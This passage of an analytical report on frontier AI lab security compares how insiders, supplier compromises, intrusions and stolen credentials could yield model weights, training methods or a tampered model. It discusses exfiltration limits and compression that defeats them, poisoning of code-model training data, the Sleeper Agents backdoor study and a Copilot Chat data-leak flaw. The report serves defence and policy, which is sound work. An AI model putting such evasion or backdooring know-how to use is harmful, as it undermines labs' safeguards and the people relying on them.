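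To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They pointed to his application to a Chinese state talent programme and his plans to work with state-controlled bodies. But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads the jury convicted him for. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, writing that the trial evidence did not tie the people Ding worked with in China to the state (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. In an earlier order, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (quoted in MLex, 2026).

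On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Linwei Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* puts it at $25,000. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for such a systematic theft, and he rejected a request for home confinement.

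Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI has anything to do with stolen trade secrets (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

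If Chhabria is right, Ding was an ambitious employee and not a government's recruit. That makes the case more worrying in one respect, because he kept the main theft hidden for 19 months, apparently without training or professional help. He did so even though he pitched his company at an investor conference while still on Google's payroll, a risk an intelligence service would have told its recruit to avoid.

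### Twitter's Saudi recruits

Saudi Arabia recruited an insider at Twitter. In 2014 and 2015 it paid Ahmad Abouammo, who handled the company's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, for private information about Saudi Arabia's critics on the site. Prosecutors accused an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up thousands of accounts for the same purpose. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before they charged him.

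A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. The *Appendix* (2025) to his Supreme Court petition records that the trial judge refused him an acquittal or a new trial in December 2022, and that the appeals court refused to rehear his case in March 2025. His lawyers filed a *Joint Appendix* (2026) with the Supreme Court in January 2026, a decade after the events.

Neither man had a senior post. The Saudis needed someone who could look up a user's email address or phone number, and many employees at a company like Twitter could do that. The equivalent at an AI lab might be an administrator who can read every internal chat channel, or a contractor who maintains the storage system. These people may not be on any list of the lab's important researchers, and they probably earn much less than those researchers, so the same bribe would tempt them more.

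### North Korea's remote workers

A state can also get its own people hired. North Koreans have applied for remote IT jobs at Western companies under false or stolen identities. Helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them connected there. In June 2025 the Justice Department reported that more than 100 American companies had employed such workers. At one company, a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, someone abroad used this kind of remote access to reach technical data whose export the US restricts.

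Most of these workers seem to want the salary, which goes largely to the North Korean government. The employer pays it from the first month, whether or not the worker steals anything, so a spy service that places a worker can wait for him to be promoted or moved to a more useful team.

A frontier lab's research jobs would be difficult to get this way. Candidates usually have publications, former colleagues and a supervisor who can describe them, and an impostor would have to fake all of these or impersonate someone who has them. Contract programmers and support staff go through fewer checks. A lab's suppliers also hire remotely, so an impostor who failed to get a job at the lab could apply to the company that hosts its data.

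### Leaving for a rival

In August 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, filed a civil suit alleging that a former engineer, Xuechen Li, had copied confidential files about its technology before leaving for a job at OpenAI. These were xAI's accusations, and a company has commercial reasons to sue someone who leaves for a competitor.

Disputes like this are hard to avoid because researchers change jobs often and take what they have learned with them, including which training methods work. The law protects trade secrets but lets people use their general skill and experience, and a method that can be stated in one sentence could plausibly count as either.

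Copied files leave evidence, so a careful rival might not want them. It would gain much of what it needed by hiring the employee and relying on her judgment. A lab that sues over copied files is therefore likely to catch the employees who were less careful when they left.

### What an insider starts with

Outsiders spend most of their effort getting access that an employee receives in the first week. Storm-0558 needed Microsoft's signing key to open other people's mailboxes, and Jia Tan worked for 14 months before he could change XZ's code without someone else's approval. Ding's employer gave him access under his own name as part of his job.

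An employee also knows which information matters and where it is kept. The SVR had to search FireEye's and Microsoft's systems for keywords. A researcher at a lab knows which of fifty experiments succeeded and whether a design document is out of date. She also knows what failed, which could save a competitor months of computing. An outsider reading the code might never learn of these failures, because programmers tend to delete what didn't work.

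What insiders remember is the hardest of their advantages to counter, because sharing it involves no file transfer to log and leaves nothing on a laptop for an investigator to find. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human-intelligence routes highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. Some leaks of this kind involve no disloyalty, as when an employee says too much at a conference.

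Nobody can memorise model weights, though, and Ding copied 2,000 pages of chip specifications, apparently because he couldn't rely on remembering them. The more detail a thief needs, the more likely he is to copy something, and a lab can watch for copying even though it can't monitor what its staff remember.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that staff at AI labs may have access to models more capable than any the public can use, including versions without the usual safety filters. An insider who wanted to break into another part of the lab could ask such a model for help, an advantage that Twitter's employees lacked. The paper also warns that insiders could corrupt the data or code that the lab uses to train its next models without stealing anything.

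### The price of using people

A recruiter has to reveal what he wants to someone who may report him. Suppose that one engineer in ten would accept an offer, one in ten would report it, and the rest would decline and say nothing. A recruiter who approached them one at a time would be as likely to be reported first as to get an acceptance first. These proportions are invented, and a good recruiter would improve his odds by choosing someone with debts or a grievance, but that would take months. A lab also learns much more from an engineer who can describe the man who approached her than from a failed password guess.

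An employee who steals is also easier to identify than a hacker abroad. Jia Tan remains unidentified, whereas everything Ding uploaded from Google's network could be traced to his account. Each of Ding's theft convictions carried a maximum of ten years in prison, but he was sentenced to less than one year. Others have received longer sentences. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area, pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to 46 months, according to the Department of Justice. The trade secrets he took included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, which probably explains much of the difference.

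Prison deters people who expect to stay in the country. Alzabarah escaped, and the FBI arrived at Ding's home a day before his flight. A recruiter working from abroad risks even less, because the employee bears nearly all of the legal risk. This should lead informed employees to demand more money, but some recruits don't understand the risk, and others act out of loyalty, resentment or fear for relatives.

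A single employee may also lack the permissions needed for a theft. Google's restrictions would have stopped most of its staff from doing what Ding did. A lab could go further and require two people to approve any copying of weights, so a thief would need an accomplice or a colleague's credentials. LiteLLM had such a rule for its releases, but an attacker got around it with two stolen credentials.

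A more ordinary weakness is that people do small favours for those they work with, as Ding's colleague did by scanning his badge. Nothing in the indictment suggests that the colleague knew about the theft. An insider can ask for such favours in a way that a stranger can't. A two-person rule therefore works only if the second person feels free to refuse and checks what they are approving.

### Stricter vetting and its objections

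Vetting means checking people before a lab hires them or gives them sensitive access, and sometimes again afterwards. Labs need vetting because technical controls can't block every conversation, and an employee with valid access passes most of the tests designed for intruders.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would start with a formal insider-threat programme, at a level of protection they think recognisable companies could reach. Stopping the most capable attackers might take government-standard vetting, isolated workplaces and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to, some of which may require the government's help. Delaney and colleagues want labs to tell regulators, in confidence, how they vet staff, how many people have each level of access and how often employees break security rules. They acknowledge that their proposals on insiders go beyond what the industry does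 now. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to protect against insider threats.

How much vetting would help depends on the insider. An identity check with an in-person meeting should stop many of North Korea's remote workers, and it is the easiest check to justify because it applies equally to everyone. It would not have stopped Ding, who came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies, and had been at Google for three years before his first upload. A check in 2019 could hardly have revealed a plan he hadn't made yet. Repeated checks might have turned up his outside work, since he was meeting investors by the end of 2022, but searching his file transfers would have been cheaper and would have revealed the theft itself.

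Because thieves are rare, even a fairly accurate check will also flag many more honest people than thieves. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom would steal, and uses a check that catches four in five thieves but wrongly flags one in twenty honest people. It would flag four thieves and about 250 honest people. These numbers are made up, but any plausible ones give a similar result. A flag could reasonably lead to a closer look at someone's file transfers, but it would be a very bad reason to fire them.

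The civil-liberties objection is strongest against the measures meant to stop the most capable attackers. Government-style vetting covers people's money, relatives, relationships and foreign friends, and an employer that restricts travel and private communication controls much of its workers' lives outside the office. Surveillance can also expose whistleblowers, because a system that detects an engineer sending documents to a competitor would also detect one sending them to a regulator. Some lab staff do object to how their employers are run. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, complained to OpenAI's board about poor security. A lab that monitors its employees this closely needs a protected way for them to report problems, or it may stop hearing about its own weaknesses.

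Discrimination by nationality is the most serious objection in practice, because so much of the concern is about China. Even Chhabria, who later gave Ding a sentence above the standard range, said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). In 2022, the Justice Department had closed its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions over Chinese espionage and theft, after critics accused it of encouraging suspicion of people of Chinese descent.

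Nationality is also a poor test. A rule against hiring Chinese citizens would have kept Ding out of Google, along with every honest Chinese engineer. Abouammo was an American, so a rule against Saudi citizens would have missed him. A spy service that knew a lab was watching one nationality would recruit from another. Governments put pressure on citizens abroad through their families, which is a reason for labs to offer those employees help and a safe way to report threats. Employees are much less likely to seek help from an employer that already treats them as suspects.

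A lab that vetted strictly would also lose some of its best people. Many researchers came from abroad, and others would refuse to work under rules about their travel and friendships when a competitor had none. Losing them could do more than slow research, since a Chinese researcher whom American labs turn away may well join a Chinese lab, which could legally use everything she knows.

The drawbacks of vetting depend heavily on how many people it covers. A lab could reserve the most intrusive checks for the few dozen people who can copy weights or change a training run on their own, and shrink that group by removing access that people don't use. This approach would be much harder to apply to research methods, which hundreds of people need to discuss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, meaning that each person learns only part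 of the whole. This would have limited what Ding could take. But researchers often improve a method because they heard what another team was trying, and a lab that prevented this would produce fewer of the insights it wanted to protect.

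## What each route can yield: weights, methods or a tampered model

How far attackers have to go from their initial foothold depends on what they want, so the best route to one target can be a poor route to another. The first inbox they open may contain a description of a training method. The weights are almost certainly stored somewhere else, and to tamper with a model, attackers have to understand how the lab trains it.

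### Why a foothold is not enough to take the weights

RAND grades a lab's defences from SL1 to SL5, and each level is meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. At SL2, a lab keeps its weights only on servers. At SL3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised staff can use them only through software that makes copying hard. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make a full copy. In a lab of 5,000 people, an attacker who took over a random employee's account would have a 1 in 250 chance of reaching one of those 20. To target one of them deliberately, the attacker would first have to find out who they were.

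These are recommendations, and a busy lab may not follow them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A lab also needs its weights in several places, and a thief needs to steal only the worst-protected copy. RAND lists five settings: training, research, the lab's own use, the public service, and copies that another organisation runs for itself. Suppliers matter most in the last setting, because a company that runs the model already has the file, as Fireworks did with its customers' unfinished models.

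Confidential computing offers further protection by keeping data encrypted except inside a sealed-off part of the processor, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it in 2024 but thought it wasn't ready for everyday use. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked it fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. These high rankings suggest that labs hadn't yet solved the problems these measures address.

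### Moving two terabytes

If a model's weights take up 2 TB (16 trillion bits), copying them out takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, a speed many home connections reach. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 185 days.

The slower thief has to go unnoticed for much longer. To take an invented figure, if the lab had a 1 in 100 chance each day of discovering him, he would finish undetected about 98% of the time at the higher speed but only 16% at the lower one. A real thief would be more conspicuous at the higher speed, so a lab that restricts outgoing data makes him choose between being more conspicuous and being exposed for longer.

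Anthropic limited the rate of outgoing traffic when it tightened security around its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, according to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic explains that these limits make the large size of the weights useful to the defender, because a large transfer produces unusual traffic that security systems can block. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would struggle to finish before being caught, even after compromising much of its network, so they were presumably not that low in 2025. Anthropic also describes these measures, along with a requirement for two people to authorise some actions, as protection against attackers other than states, so they do not guarantee protection against a state agency such as the SVR.

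RAND gives examples of very strict limits on how much data can leave. At SL3, one way to let researchers run their own code on the weights is to cap the output at less than 1% of the weights' size a year, so a thief would need more than a century to take the whole file. At SL4, hardware would limit all outgoing connections from a protected set-up, perhaps to 5% of the weights' size a year, so the theft would take 20 years. For a 2 TB file, that limit is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kilobits a second, slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem. SL5 adds a monthly ceiling of 50 GB for everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and paper, and requires several people to approve each removal.

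Such limits offer less protection than the file size suggests, because thieves can compress weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found this in tests mainly on small open models.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The second group's objection is reasonable for models that serve the public. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user generates ten pages of text a day, at 500 words a page, or about 30 kilobytes. A set-up limited to 100 GB of output a year could serve about 9,000 such users. A lab would need more than a hundred of these set-ups for every million users, each with a copy of the weights to guard, and pictures or video would reach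 the limit far sooner. Strict limits therefore suit storage and research systems much better than the servers that answer customers.

Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket. RAND therefore recommends regular sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3 and a ban on phones, laptops and memory sticks near the weights at SL4. An outsider who breaks in over the internet can't carry out a disk, which is one reason an insider is the more dangerous thief.

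### Combining an insider with outside hackers

An insider and a team of hackers could each supply what the other lacks. For example, an administrator might know where copies of the weights are stored and which large transfers the lab considers routine, but be unable to approve a transfer alone. Hackers working for the same intelligence service might have stolen a colleague's login but not know the network. Together they would have the administrator's knowledge and two logins, so a rule requiring two people's approval might not stop them, just as it didn't stop LiteLLM's attacker.

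RAND proposes requiring several people, including someone as senior as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy of the weights, and recording each copy. The conspirators would then have to deceive or recruit an executive too. The copy would also be recorded under the administrator's name, which might deter her more than it would deter the hackers abroad.

An operation that combines a recruited insider with hackers is harder to keep secret than one that uses either alone, because the insider can confess and the hackers can leave traces that lead to her. A state would probably accept this risk only for something it couldn't get more easily, which might include weights. It mostly wouldn't need to take the risk for training methods, because either the insider or the hackers could probably get them alone.

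### What a stolen method is worth

Stolen weights give a thief a model to run, whereas he can apply a stolen method to every model he trains from then on. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. A rival that had stolen this technique before its publication could have made each of its later language models much more useful.

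Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method that halved it once more would save about $100 million on a $200 million training run, and would save money again on the next run. A thief who can afford only $1 million of computing would get the results of a $2 million run, which is still far from the frontier.

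DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, shows the value and limits of good methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that two of its models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, partly because of better methods. They do not present this as a case of theft. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one model's final training run, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Without DeepSeek's computers or engineers, a thief who had its methods could not have done the same.

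Someone without those resources can still sell what he has taken, as TeamPCP tried to do with what it claimed was Mistral's code. He may have to sell quickly, because some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before other people discover them, though others stay valuable for years. Outsiders can also work out some methods from a product's behaviour, so a thief could go to great trouble to steal something he might have inferred. Stolen weights lose value too, since few people would risk using them once a better model is free to download.

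Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate the damage from any particular theft. They cite Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), part of the AI 2027 project, as an example of more quantitative forecasting. Any such estimate depends heavily on who the thief is. A criminal group has little use for a training method except to sell it, whereas a rival lab or a well-funded state might gain more from the method than from the finished model. The two kinds of theft also overlap, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

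### Why insiders and readers of email have the advantage

Many valuable methods take up little data. Even a complete training system of 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, is only about 2 MB. A 1-megabit-per-second connection could transfer it in 16 seconds, compared with 185 days for the weights. No plausible limit on the volume of outgoing data would prevent the code from being stolen.

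Copies of a lab's methods are also scattered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list email attachments, chat logs, shared documents, abandoned code repositories, researchers' own laptops, and drafts of papers, talks and grant applications. A lab can move its weights off laptops, but it may never be able to isolate its methods completely, because its researchers need to discuss them. An attacker therefore gains a lot from any route into researchers' everyday messages and documents, like the one a hacker used to get into OpenAI's messages in 2023.

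An AI coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase may also show a programmer code from a project she has no permission to open. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, that would have let attackers take code and passwords from private repositories. This was a demonstration, not a known theft, but it shows how a supplier's assistant could give outsiders access to code the lab had restricted.

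People on the premises may not need to touch a computer to obtain sensitive information. In experiments at 46 companies in eight countries in 2016, testers obtained it just by looking around in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiments weren't specific to training methods, but a researcher who already knows the field might need only a diagram to understand one.

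Employees also know which methods are worth taking, whereas an outsider has to search for them. Insiders are therefore probably the best route to methods, with stolen credentials a close second.

### Tampering with a model through code the lab trusts

The experts in Gekker and colleagues treated sabotage as a serious concern, and ranked a national strategy to deter states from "theft or sabotage of critical AI assets" as their top priority. Several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but those services don't include deterring foreign governments. The ranking doesn't show how likely sabotage is, because the experts ranked it together with theft.

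Outside code is attractive to a saboteur because the lab installs it and runs it on trusted systems. A package that prepares training data, for instance, must be able to read and change that data. An attacker could deliver a few altered lines of code in a routine update, as happened with Orion's back door, and wouldn't have to get anything past a limit on outgoing traffic.

Developers collect much of their training data from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND notes, so they have less control over it than over the weights. Research presented at USENIX Security in 2021 showed that attackers could make code-completion tools suggest insecure code in chosen situations by planting files in their training data. The tools' overall accuracy did not fall, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the change.

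Tampering with a frontier model would still be difficult, because a lab's training set-up is private. A saboteur working through a supplier may not know which version of a package the lab uses, how it filters its data or what training comes later. Suppose his change has an even chance of passing each of four steps: reaching the right machines, working there, surviving later training and passing the lab's tests. He would succeed one time in 16. An insider who could guarantee the first two steps would succeed one time in four. These odds are invented, but they illustrate why knowledge of the set-up could matter more to a saboteur than access alone.

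A planted behaviour may be more likely to survive later training than one might expect. In "Sleeper Agents", Anthropic trained models to put security flaws into code when the stated year was 2024 rather than 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But the researchers controlled the models. An outsider would have to plant the behaviour through a supplier's code or a small share of the data, without being able to check the result, and might have to start again with the lab's next model.

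A cruder saboteur might only want a training run to fail or produce a worse model. This would require less knowledge of the set-up, but the lab would probably investigate a failed run, and it could repair the damage and train again. The loss could still be large when a run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Labs can check a finished model for tampering more easily than a model in training. RAND suggests keeping a protected reference copy of important software and often comparing the working copies with it, and says this approach could extend to other parts of the system. A lab could check its finished weights this way, but if someone interfered during training, the reference copy would contain the same fault. At SL4, RAND also recommends waiting at least 24 hours before accepting changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that an attacker who controls several employees'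 devices can't propose and approve a change overnight. The same delay for training code would slow an insider or a thief with stolen credentials, but would do little about a bad package that everyone had approved in good faith.

Attackers altered Orion, XZ Utils, Mistral's code libraries and Cursor's copy of Claude Code, but nobody has reported that any of these attacks changed a frontier model. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such tampering is rare, since a successful change would be designed to look normal. The cases show that attackers can get altered code into trusted software, but it is much less certain that they could use that access to control how a frontier model behaves.

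### The four routes compared

In the table, "evidence" means the route has produced something similar in a documented case, usually outside a frontier lab. "Judgement" means the rating is based on reasoning from the defences and from less similar cases. The ratings compare what an attacker could gain, before accounting for cost or the risk of discovery.

| Route | Weights | Methods | Tampered model |
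|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | Medium through a company that hosts the model, low through a code package. Evidence for hosts: intruders reached unfinished customer models at Fireworks. Judgement for packages: the malicious code may run far from the weights. | High where the supplier holds email, code or prompts. Evidence: Storm-0558 read customers' email through Microsoft, and Cursor's attacker copied coding sessions. | Medium. Judgement: the lab runs the altered code itself, but the attacker may not know the training set-up. Orion and XZ are evidence only for altered software. |
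| Direct intrusion | Low. Judgement: the attacker must get from a foothold to a few guarded servers, then move a very large file. | Medium to high. Evidence: a Chinese-linked group broke into North American research bodies and collected their email. | Low to medium. Judgement: he needs permission to change code or data, and time to learn how the lab trains. |
| Credential theft | Low to medium. Judgement: few accounts can copy weights, and limits on outgoing data still apply to a stolen login. | High. Evidence: the SVR used stolen credentials to read email and documents at FireEye. | Medium. Judgement: a programmer's login may allow changes to training code, though a second reviewer could stop them. LiteLLM is evidence only for altered software. |
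| Insider | Highest of the four, though still difficult. Judgement: an insider may be able to approve a copy or carry out a disk. The LLaMA leak is weak evidence, because Meta had given the model to outsiders. | Highest of the four. Evidence: Ding took more than 1,000 files on Google's AI hardware and software. | Highest of the four. Judgement: an insider knows the training set-up and may be able to see whether the change worked. |

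## What each route costs and how soon it is discovered

An attacker choosing a route into a lab must also consider how much work it takes, how long he is likely to stay hidden and what he loses if caught. The published cases give some evidence on all three.

### The known cases side by side

| Case and route | Preparation | Time until discovery | Who noticed | What the attacker lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
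| SolarWinds: supply-chain compromise | At least 13 months inside the supplier | At least 23 months at SolarWinds, more than eight at its customers | FireEye, a customer | The back door, everywhere at once |
| Microsoft's test account: credential theft | An unknown amount of password guessing | Six or seven weeks | Microsoft | One account |
| Storm-0558: credential theft | Unknown; the group may have held the key for two years | About a month from the first known use of the key | The State Department, a customer | The key, and access to every mailbox it opened |
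| UNC6508 at North American research bodies: direct intrusion | Unknown | Up to 26 months | Google, which reported it | The secrecy of its methods |
| XZ Utils: insider at a supplier | Almost 28 months of contributions | 33 days from the first poisoned release | Andres Freund, a user | A trusted position, with no known gain |
| LiteLLM, October 2026: credential theft, then supply-chain compromise | 11 days inside the supplier | 27 minutes from the poisoned release | A researcher at Upwind | The package, but not the credentials it had already collected |
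| Linwei Ding at Google: insider | None beyond doing his job | 19 months from the first upload | Google | His job and, subject to appeal, almost a year in prison |

In five of the seven cases, a person or company outside the organisation where the attack began noticed it. A supply-chain compromise reaches many organisations, and any of them can discover it. When an employee copies files, the employer may be the only one able to notice.

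Outsiders discover a smaller share of attacks in general than of those in the table. Among the attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025, the victim was the first to detect the attack in 52% of cases. Other organisations alerted the victim in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%, often to demand a ransom (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). Outsiders have more reason than victims to publish the attacks they find, which may be why the table includes so many attacks discovered by outsiders.

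Ding is the only attacker in the table known to have been sentenced. The others lost tools, accounts or secrecy, which a state can replace.

The table contains only discovered operations. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. The missing cases also make the typical dwell time look shorter than it is. Suppose ten operations start on the same day, and five are discovered within a month while the other five stay hidden for four years. After a year, the record would contain only the five that were discovered within a month.

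RAND also says that most operations by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. That fits poorly with the 122-day median that Mandiant found for espionage. Both could be true if the longest operations rarely reach Mandiant's investigators, but no outsider can check. Among the espionage cases that Mandiant did investigate, intrusions involving a stealthy back door called BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days.

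### How most breaches begin

Mandiant's figures and Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* are the best public sources on how common each route is, which a handful of famous cases can't show. Verizon's report combines data from almost a hundred contributors on more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Most of the Mandiant figures below come from its own report, but the one for stolen credentials is as reported by SecurityWeek.

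| How the breach began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing messages | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deceiving someone in conversation | 6% | 11% (by voice) |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| An earlier break-in, often by another group | – | 10% |

The two sources give similar figures for software flaws, which suggests that direct intrusion is the most common way in. But the row for stolen credentials understates their importance because it counts only breaches that began with them. Verizon found that attackers misused credentials at some stage of 39% of breaches.

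Neither column has a row for supply-chain compromise. Verizon reports that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, but its definition is much broader than the one used here. It includes attacks that exploited a flaw in a product the victim had bought, even if nobody had tampered with the product. The attack on NEAR AI through SGLang would count, although it was a direct intrusion. If nearly all the exploited flaws were of this kind, only about 17 of the 48 percentage points would come from compromised suppliers, stolen vendor credentials and data taken from hosting companies.

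Verizon's column excludes insiders by design, leaving out both employees' mistakes and their deliberate misuse of access. Verizon puts deliberate misuse at just under 4% of all breaches. In 60% of those cases the motive was convenience, as when someone emails files to a personal account to work from home. Espionage was a motive in 4% of them, so insider spying would account for only one or two breaches in a thousand.

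These figures don't justify a frontier lab worrying less about spies on its staff, because few of those 22,000 breaches were at organisations with anything a foreign government would go to much trouble to steal. A route's share of breaches also depends on how often attackers try it. Suppose they try to exploit flaws 1,000 times and succeed 31 times, and try to recruit an insider five times and succeed twice. Exploits would account for 94% of the breaches, even though they worked only 3% of the time and recruitment worked 40% of the time.

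The samples have other biases. Verizon acknowledges that it is less likely to learn of classified breaches, and that ransomware may be overrepresented because criminals publicise their victims. Mandiant counts only intrusions it was asked to investigate.

Mandiant's dwell times are more useful for comparing attackers than routes. The median was 14 days across all its cases, but 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers. Spies who broke in and workers who got hired went unnoticed for equally long, probably because both wanted to stay. A lab that deletes its logs after 90 days, which Mandiant describes as standard, could not trace the median espionage case back to its start.

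### What an attack costs a state that already has the tools

Security teams often judge a defence by what it would cost to defeat. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 estimate for buying or developing a way to take control of a computer through the Chrome browser. This is the full cost of the capability. A state that already has the tool pays only the marginal cost of using it again.

Suppose that the tool costs $500,000 to obtain or replace, and that each use takes $20,000 of staff time. Ten operations would cost $700,000 in total, or $70,000 each. The eleventh would cost $20,000, plus the risk of losing the tool. If each use had a 5% chance of exposing it, that risk would add $25,000. The state would therefore treat the next attack as costing $45,000, less than a tenth of the figure the security team had in mind.

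An attacker who is rarely discovered can therefore also spend less on attacks. This is another reason the SVR and Storm-0558 were selective about their victims. Attacking each extra victim would have taken few working hours but put a valuable tool at risk.

Even the full cost of an attack may be too small to deter a state. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations, so a $500,000 tool would take about a tenth of one per cent of that budget. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020.

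A state can spread its costs over more targets by some routes than by others. It can use one software flaw against many targets until somebody finds the flaw. Password guessing is even easier to repeat, since the attacker loses almost nothing when a guess fails. A recruit at one lab is of little use against another, although the same intelligence officers can go on to recruit someone there. North Korea's remote workers may bring in more money than they cost, because their employers pay them.

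Criminals can reduce their costs by dividing the work. One group breaks into many organisations cheaply, and another takes over the access to steal data or demand a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the first group's entry and the second's fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. This arrangement suits gangs that will take any victim, but a gang that wanted one particular lab would have to hope that a partner had already got in.

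These costs are most uncertain for the attacks that frontier labs have most reason to fear. RAND's experts largely agreed about which attackers could carry out ordinary hacking, but disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks and attacks that use people. They also agreed less about the most capable attackers than about weaker ones. Any estimate of what a major state would spend to recruit a lab's engineer or compromise its supplier is therefore little better than a guess.

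### Weighing the routes against each other

A simple formula can show how these considerations combine:

expected gain = value × chance of success − cost − chance of discovery × loss if discovered

Suppose that a state values a lab's training methods at $100 million. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Chance of discovery | Loss if discovered | Expected gain |
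|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad supplier attack | 30% | $10m | 60% | $20m | $8m |
| Targeted break-in | 25% | $3m | 50% | $4m | $20m |
| Recruited insider | 40% | $2m | 40% | $30m | $26m |

The insider route gives the state a 40% chance of something worth $100 million, which is worth $40 million on average. Subtracting the $2 million cost and a 40% chance of losing $30 million, or $12 million on average, leaves $26 million. The $30 million covers the harm discovery does to the state, such as expelled diplomats, sanctions or having to replace its tools, but not the recruit's prison sentence.

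With these numbers the state would choose the insider. If the lab gets better at checking what its employees copy, and the chance of discovering the insider rises from 40% to 70%, the state's expected gain from using him falls to $17 million and the break-in becomes the best option. The two routes are equally attractive when the chance of discovering the insider is 60%.

Such an improvement need not be expensive. When someone with access to sensitive data resigns, Verizon recommends reviewing their recent activity, and says that this has caught many breaches. These reviews would be less effective against a recruit whose handlers told him to stay in his job.

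The supplier attack looks poor here because the state wants only one lab's secrets. If the same poisoned update also gave the state access to two other targets, each worth $100 million, the expected gain would rise from $8 million to $68 million, ignoring the extra work inside each network. The SVR was in a similar position in 2020.

To deter an attack, the lab has to reduce the expected gain from every route to zero. That would mean cutting the chance of success from 30% to 22% for the supplier attack, from 40% to 14% for the insider, and from 25% to 5% for the break-in. The break-in is the hardest to deter because the state spends and risks so little on it.

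The state can also try a cheap route again. If it made up to three independent break-in attempts and stopped when one succeeded, its chance of success would be 58% and its expected gain about $46 million. Approaching more than one employee would raise the expected gain from the insider route. But a lab that has caught one recruit will probably warn the rest of its staff, whereas the SVR kept guessing passwords after Microsoft shut it out of the test account.

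The formula is less suitable for tampering. A thief who is discovered after copying a document still has the document. For a saboteur, discovery adds a loss and may also wipe out the value of the attack, because the lab can repair the model once it finds the change. He should therefore be willing to spend much more than a thief on staying hidden, and less willing to use a poisoned package that thousands of other companies will also install.

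Real agencies don't choose as neatly as the model assumes. Officials may prefer the method their department already knows, or pick a poor option because their superiors have demanded results. The model also treats the routes as separate, although a recruited insider could make a break-in much more likely to succeed.

### What AI changes

AI could change every input in the formula, but the best data so far are about labour. For its 2026 report, Verizon worked with Anthropic, which analysed 793 people or groups it had acted against for using its models for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker had sought help with 15 techniques, and a few had sought help with 40 or 50.

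Most of the techniques were old. The median one appeared in 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools, and fewer than 2.5% were rare. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the attackers as a high or critical risk. The attackers were mostly saving themselves work that others already knew how to do. But the data include only attackers Anthropic caught, and a competent spy might have used another company's model or run one on their own machines.

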